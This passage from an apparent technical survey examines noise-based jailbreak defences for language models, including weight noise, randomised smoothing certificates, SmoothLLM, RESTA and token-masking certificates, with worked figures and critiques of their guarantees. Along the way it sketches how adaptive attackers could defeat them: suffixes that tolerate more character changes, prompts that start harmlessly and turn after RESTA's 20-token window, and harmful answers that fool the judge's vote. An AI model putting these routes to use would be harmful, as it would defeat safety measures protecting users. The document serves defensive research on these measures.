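A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and even the natural logarithm of that number is about 207. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every suffix shows that about 10,600 draws would be enough for the operator to be 99% sure that no suffix works on a share of the fixed set more than ten percentage points above its true s(x). That is far too many model runs per answer. A smaller set might be enough if it stays secret, at least until the attacker has learned from enough queries.

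### Tolerance of noise and protection from it

Operators want a model that behaves normally under noise, and can train it to do so. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied defences that randomly change an image before the classifier sees it. They found that training the classifier to tolerate these changes removes much of the protection. If the classifier gives the same label whatever the random change, an attacker can ignore the change too.

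They demonstrate this with a toy problem in which each input is one number, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier without noise checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds noise that averages 1, and training moves the classifier's boundary to compensate. Their formulas give these results when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5:

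| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, boundary unchanged | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, boundary adjusted by training | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Vote over many draws after training | 84% | 69% | 82% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column. On that measure, noise helps at first, training removes part of the benefit, and the vote removes the rest by recreating the original classifier. But noise never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. Noise makes the classifier err more often even before an attack, and the last column excludes those errors.

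Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off with photographs. They applied random transformations or Gaussian noise to images from ten ImageNet classes, then trained the classifier further on images altered in the same way. The extra training improved ordinary accuracy, but attacks then succeeded nearly every time against the transformations and much more often than before against the noise.

Many random defences were weak even before any such training. Gao and colleagues repeated published attacks on five of them with one draw per step instead of many, adjusting the size and number of steps where necessary. The attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Against one defence, 200 gradient computations were enough, while the original attack had used 30,000. In their summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they say that randomness hinders attackers with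 few queries, but they found no evidence that these defences work against attackers with full access.

Qin and colleagues found that training on noisy images improved their defence against attackers who see only scores. The training let them raise the noise from 0.02 to 0.05 while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.6% to 92.4%. The failure rate of the NES attack rose from 5% to 52%, but the trained classifier already resisted 41% of NES attacks without noise. For the Square attack, the failure rate was 12% with noise alone, 6% with training alone and 38% with both.

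Tolerance can therefore weaken the defence, because a given amount of noise disrupts attacks less, or strengthen it, because the operator can use more noise. For weight noise, training that widens the safety basin should raise σ_cost, the noise level at which the damage to the model becomes unacceptable. It may also raise σ_attack, the level needed to stop adversarial prompts, so the operator has to measure both again after training.

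## Seeking a guarantee through randomised smoothing

An evaluator can put a limit on s(x) for one prompt by testing it on many draws of the weight noise, but an operator needs a limit for every prompt an attacker might write. Randomised smoothing gives roughly this kind of limit for image classifiers. The corresponding guarantee for weight noise covers changes to the weights, not to the prompt.

### The smoothing theorem

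Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. Take any classifier and any image x, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Suppose the classifier gives label A to a share of at least p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. A vote over all possible noisy copies then still gives A for every image whose distance from x is less than

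R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard Gaussian falls below with probability p, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 could mean changing one pixel by its full range or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each.

The proof imagines the worst classifier that fits the facts:

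1. Fix a change v to the image. An opponent may design the classifier, as long as it gives A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. The opponent wants A to be as rare as possible among the noisy copies of x + v.
2. The opponent should therefore give A to the points that are common around x and rare around x + v. These lie on the side of x that faces away from v, so the worst classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to v.
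3. Along the direction of v, the noise is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The boundary has to lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x for A to keep its share p.
4. Moving the image by ‖v‖ brings it that much closer to the boundary. The share of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖ is less than R.

In the example, the share of A is at least 91% at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1. The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. The guarantee can't be improved without such an assumption, because the linear classifier in step 2 changes its vote just beyond R.

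The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 97. Cohen and colleagues used that noise level for a radius of 0.5. These are their ImageNet results:

| σ | Correct without attack | Radius | Provably correct within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
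| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

They had to train the classifier on noisy images first, since an ordinary classifier often mislabels them and p is then too low.

Nobody can run every noisy copy, so p has to come from a sample. Even if all n copies in the sample agree, the evaluator can say with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The radius therefore grows very slowly with n:

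| Copies, all in agreement | Radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. A vote over 100 copies, which is enough for everyday use, took 0.15 seconds. But the vote sometimes has to abstain when the result is close, and an attacker can make this happen often by pushing images towards a tie.

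### Smoothing over weights

The argument also applies to noise in things other than images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states it for any yes-or-no function and any two noise distributions. If the function usually returns yes under one distribution, and the other distribution is close enough, it must also return yes fairly often under the other.

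For weight noise, let r(θ, x) be the share of draws on which the model refuses prompt x. If someone changes the original weights from θ to θ′, the theorem gives

r(θ′, x) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(r(θ, x)) − ‖θ′ − θ‖/σ).

The same prompt x appears on both sides of the formula, so the guarantee does not extend to a different prompt x′. A model could refuse a plain request on every draw, which gives that refusal an unlimited radius, and still obey the same request on every draw when a suffix is added. The theorem would also certify a successful attack, because if an adversarial prompt succeeds on 99% of draws, a vote over draws will keep producing the forbidden answer for any change of weights smaller than 2.33σ.

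The guarantee suits problems in which the weights change and the input doesn't. Chen and colleagues use it to limit how much damage further training can do to a model's refusals. At σ = 0.003, Qwen2.5 7B has an average safety score of at least 0.9. By the formula, the average score stays above one half if training moves the weights by less than 0.003 × 1.28 ≈ 0.0038. A simpler version of the theorem, which only limits the slope of the average score, gives a limit of 0.0030.

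They describe the guarantee as loose, and a single training step can exceed its radius. The first step of Adam, a common training algorithm, moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate. With 7 billion weights and a learning rate of 0.00001, that is a distance of about 0.8, or 200 times the guaranteed radius. The radius grows in proportion to σ, so the basin would have to be hundreds of times wider to cover that step.

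Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They trained a model with 127 million weights to tolerate weight noise, then trained it further on examples of following instructions. It lost less of its earlier ability than models trained in three other ways. So tolerance of random noise may predict tolerance of ordinary training, even in cases the proof doesn't cover.

Watermarks are the other natural use. An owner can teach a model unusual answers to a few secret inputs to recognise stolen copies later, and a thief can try to erase these answers by changing the weights. Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, use noise on the weights to guarantee that the watermark survives any change to the weights up to a certain distance. The guarantee again covers only changes to the weights, with the secret inputs held fixed.

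### From weight noise back to prompts

There is one way to get from weight noise to a statement about inputs. Suppose a vector x enters the model's first layer, which has weight matrix W and noise E with standard deviation σ in each entry. The output (W + E)x is then Gaussian, with mean Wx and standard deviation σ‖x‖ in every entry. A second input x′ of the same length gives an output with the same spread around a different mean. Measured in noise standard deviations, the two means are

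D = ‖W(x − x′)‖ / (σ‖x‖)

apart. If the rest of the model sees only this output, the smoothing argument gives

s(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s(x)) + D).

An operator wants this kind of limit because it starts from a plain request x that the model nearly always refuses and limits the success of an adversarial prompt x′. If s(x) is 0.1%, the limit on s(x′) is 1.8% at D = 1, 46% at D = 3 and 99.8% at D = 6.

*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for Gaussian noise added inside a network. The guarantee depends only on the layers before the noise, because later layers can't make two overlapping distributions of noisy outputs easier to tell apart (the data-processing inequality from information theory). The paper's noise has the same size for every input, whereas the effect of weight noise grows with ‖x‖, so the result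 carries over to weight noise only for inputs of equal norm.

The limit turns out to be useless at realistic scales. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and weights with a standard deviation of 1/64, which on average leaves the length of a vector unchanged. Let x and x′ be two word vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other:

- The distance between them is √2 ≈ 1.41, and W leaves it at about 1.41.
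- If the noise is as large as the weights, each output entry has noise with a standard deviation of 1/64.
- D is therefore about 1.41 × 64 ≈ 90.

At D = 90 the formula shows only that s(x′) is at most 100%. Noise this large would ruin the model, and reducing it loosens the limit. With noise a tenth of the size of the weights, D is about 905. To bring D down to 1, the noise would have to be 90 times as large as the weights, or the two vectors would have to differ by less than 2% of their length. The measure that Pinot and colleagues use leads to the same conclusion. For two Gaussians it can be as low as D²/2, which is 4,096 here, and at that value their formula gives a limit of practically 100% on how far any probability can shift.

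An attacker usually changes more than one token. If 20 tokens change, and all the old and new vectors are at right angles to each other, the squared distances add up and D rises to 90 × √20 ≈ 405.

The derivation also needs several assumptions that real language models break:

- **Equal lengths.** Many models rescale the vectors before each layer, which makes this roughly true. Where lengths differ, the spread of the noise differs too, and over 4,096 entries even a difference of a few per cent is easy to detect.
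- **No way round the noisy layer.** Language models add each layer's output to its input and pass on the sum. Later layers can therefore read x directly, without the noise.
- **Independent noise in later layers.** Some models use one matrix both to read tokens in and to choose the next token, so the same noise appears at both ends.
- **Unrelated tokens.** If a token appears twice, both copies get exactly the same noise. A prompt with two different tokens in those places never produces two identical vectors, so the two noisy outputs don't overlap at all.

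The embedding table is the only layer the input cannot bypass, and Chen and colleagues apply the argument there. They treat swapping a token as changing its entry in the table, which is a change of weights, so they can use the theorem for weights. This works if the swap replaces every occurrence of the token with a token that appears nowhere else in the prompt. With σ = 0.003 and a score of 0.9, the vote is safe if the swapped embeddings differ by less than 0.0038 in total. If embeddings had 4,096 components with a standard deviation of 0.02, two unrelated tokens would be about 1.8 apart.

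Some pairs of tokens are much closer, such as the same word with and without a leading space, and the model can tolerate those swaps. Chen and colleagues say only a small fraction of swaps are this harmless. They call the analysis heuristic and exclude attacks that change the number of tokens a lot, as many jailbreaks do.

### Smoothing the prompt

An operator who wants a guarantee about prompts could put the noise in the prompt, as *SmoothLLM* does. It can randomly insert characters, replace scattered ones, or replace one continuous stretch. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and these labels are the votes.

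In the paper's own tests without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% of the time on Llama 2. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, success fell below 1% on both. Even two copies with 10% of the characters replaced reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. The defence was much less effective against PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences, and only halved that attack's success on Vicuna and GPT-4.

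It also makes the model less useful. With 5% of the characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. With more noise, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

The guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack. *SmoothLLM* supposes that a suffix is k-unstable, meaning that it always fails when at least k of its characters change and always works otherwise. The chance that one noisy copy defeats the suffix is then a matter of counting. For the average Llama 2 prompt in its tests, with 168 characters of which 95 are suffix, changing 10% means changing 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. Working through the count for ten copies gives:

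| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | One copy breaks it | The vote of ten stops the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | 0.1% |

The vote stops a fragile suffix almost every time, but it is almost useless against one that tolerates a few more changes. The proof sets no upper limit on k, so the guarantee covers only attacks already found to be fragile. Cohen and colleagues' theorem has no such condition because it covers every image within the radius, however the attacker made it. *SmoothLLM*'s assumption is close to the original hope for weight noise, that attacks will stay as fragile as the first ones tested.

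An attacker who knows the defence would search for a suffix with a high k. *SmoothLLM* reports one test of such an attack. Changing characters also changes how the text splits into tokens, so GCG has no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore optimised suffixes against a stand-in that randomly changes tokens instead, then tried them on the real defence. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones.

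That result is weak evidence of robustness. An attack adapted to a defence should normally beat one that isn't, so the stand-in may simply have been a poor substitute. A gradient-free search that scores each candidate over many random character changes would not need the stand-in.

### Smoothing the embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* proposes a defence called RESTA, which adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text but not to those of the system prompt. At each step, the model predicts the next token for each of ten noisy copies of the prompt, and the most common prediction is added to all ten. After 20 tokens, the model finishes the answer from the clean prompt, on the reasoning that an answer that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

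The tests used ready-made attack prompts from JailbreakBench. The last two rows measure how well Vicuna 13B handles ordinary instructions:

| Vicuna 13B | No defence | *SmoothLLM* | RESTA, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 94% | 7% | 2% |
| PAIR success | 84.1% | 65.8% | 30.4% |
| AlpacaEval score | 61.5% | 27.8% | 50.3% |
| IFEval score | 47% | 24% | 27.5% |

RESTA stopped more attacks and did less harm to ordinary answers. But nobody optimised these prompts against it. The defence switches off after 20 tokens, so an adaptive attacker could look for a prompt that makes the model begin harmlessly and turn to the forbidden request later.

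RESTA has no proven guarantee, and one would be hard to prove for the version in the table. That version adds noise only along each embedding's own direction, which makes the vector longer or shorter. If two tokens' embeddings point in different directions, their noisy versions lie on different lines and almost never coincide, so they lack the overlap that the smoothing argument depends on.

Another version adds noise in all directions, and the theorem does apply to its vote on the first token. At σ = 0.04, the highest level the paper plots for this version, a 99% vote share would give a radius of 0.09, about a twentieth of the distance between two unrelated tokens in the embedding example above. Ten copies are too few to establish a 99% share. Even if all ten agree, the radius at 99.9% confidence is only about 0.0001.

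### Certificates for changes of wording

Recent certificates for text count changed words instead of measuring distances. The usual method hides most of the prompt at random and takes a vote over many such partial views. Suppose the prompt has N tokens, each view keeps k of them, and the attacker has replaced r. The probability that a view contains none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k),

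where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In those views the original and the altered prompt look identical, so the model must treat them identically. The attacker controls at most the remaining share, 1 − ρ. In the worst case this much of the vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner is safe only if its lead is greater than 2(1 − ρ).

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use this method on Llama 3 8B. They hide tokens only in the user's text, leaving the system prompt and chat format intact, and train the model to judge incomplete requests. They report that GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and that the defence is provably safe against an average of 14.6 changed tokens when each masked copy keeps 70% of the text.

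The second claim doesn't follow from their proof. Their theorem requires a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ, but the last line of the proof gives 2(1 − ρ), as above. With 70% of the tokens kept and one token replaced, ρ is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4. A lead can't exceed 1, so the method certifies nothing at that setting. Their own worst-case example confirms this, because a model that changes its answer whenever it sees one trigger token would do so in 70% of the views and lose the vote. Even the formula as they state it would allow at most seven changed tokens with their 100,000 samples.

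With the correct formula, the method can certify even one replaced token only if each view keeps less than half of the text. Keeping 10% certifies at most six replaced tokens. Cheng and colleagues measured an MMLU score of 34.2% when the model saw 10% of the text and 68.3% when it saw 90%. Guessing would give 25%. To cover 20 replaced tokens, a typical length for a GCG suffix, each view can keep only about 3% of the text. The proof compares the two prompts position by position, so it covers replaced tokens but not added ones.

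The fall in GCG's success may be real, but the hiding may not account for all of it. Cheng and colleagues trained the model on most of AdvBench's harmful requests, and such training can strengthen refusals by itself.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) make more modest claims in *CluCERT*. They fill the hidden positions with similar words, discard sentences that drift from the main meaning, and take a vote over the rest. With GPT-3.5, the certificates covered an average of 1.58 changed words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for the topic of news stories and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

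Even these small numbers rest on assumptions that may not hold. The required lead is 2γ(1 − ρ), where γ, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the answer is when the filled-in words differ. The user supplies γ, and any value below 1 is an assumption about the model. The proof also requires the filled-in sentence to depend only on the words that stayed visible. But Wang and colleagues look up synonyms in a dictionary, presumably for the hidden word itself, so a word the attacker changed could still affect a view that is supposed to hide it.

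The guarantees differ in which changes they cover and in what they take for granted:

| Where the noise is | What the guarantee covers | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | Any image within a small distance | A large sample of noisy copies |
| Weights | Any small change of weights, with the prompt fixed | A large sample of draws |
| Embedding table | Swaps between nearly identical tokens | That the swaps don't create or break up repeated tokens |
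| Characters of the prompt (*SmoothLLM*) | Suffixes that break after k changes | That the attacker's suffix is one of these |
| Embeddings (RESTA) | Nothing proved | – |
| Hidden tokens | A few replaced tokens | That the model can work from a small part of the text |

### Voting on whole answers

These proofs all require a vote with a clear winner. A classifier has a short list of labels, so most noisy copies can easily produce the same one, but whole answers rarely match. Suppose that at each step of a 100-token answer, 99% of the copies that have matched so far produce the same next token. Only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the copies would produce the same whole answer, so no answer would have a majority and the theorem would give no radius.

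*SmoothLLM* votes on verdicts, so any guarantee covers only the verdict, and the safety of the answer the user receives depends on the judge's accuracy. An attacker who finds harmful answers that the judge misclassifies as harmless can use them to win the vote, and under the proof this counts as a successful defence.

Voting token by token, as RESTA does, keeps the guarantee closer to the text but takes much more computation. Each token needs its own certificate, and the guarantee for the whole answer is only as strong as the weakest of them. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 100 is wrong could be as high as 10%. At 100,000 copies per token, certifying a 100-token answer would take 10 million runs of the model.
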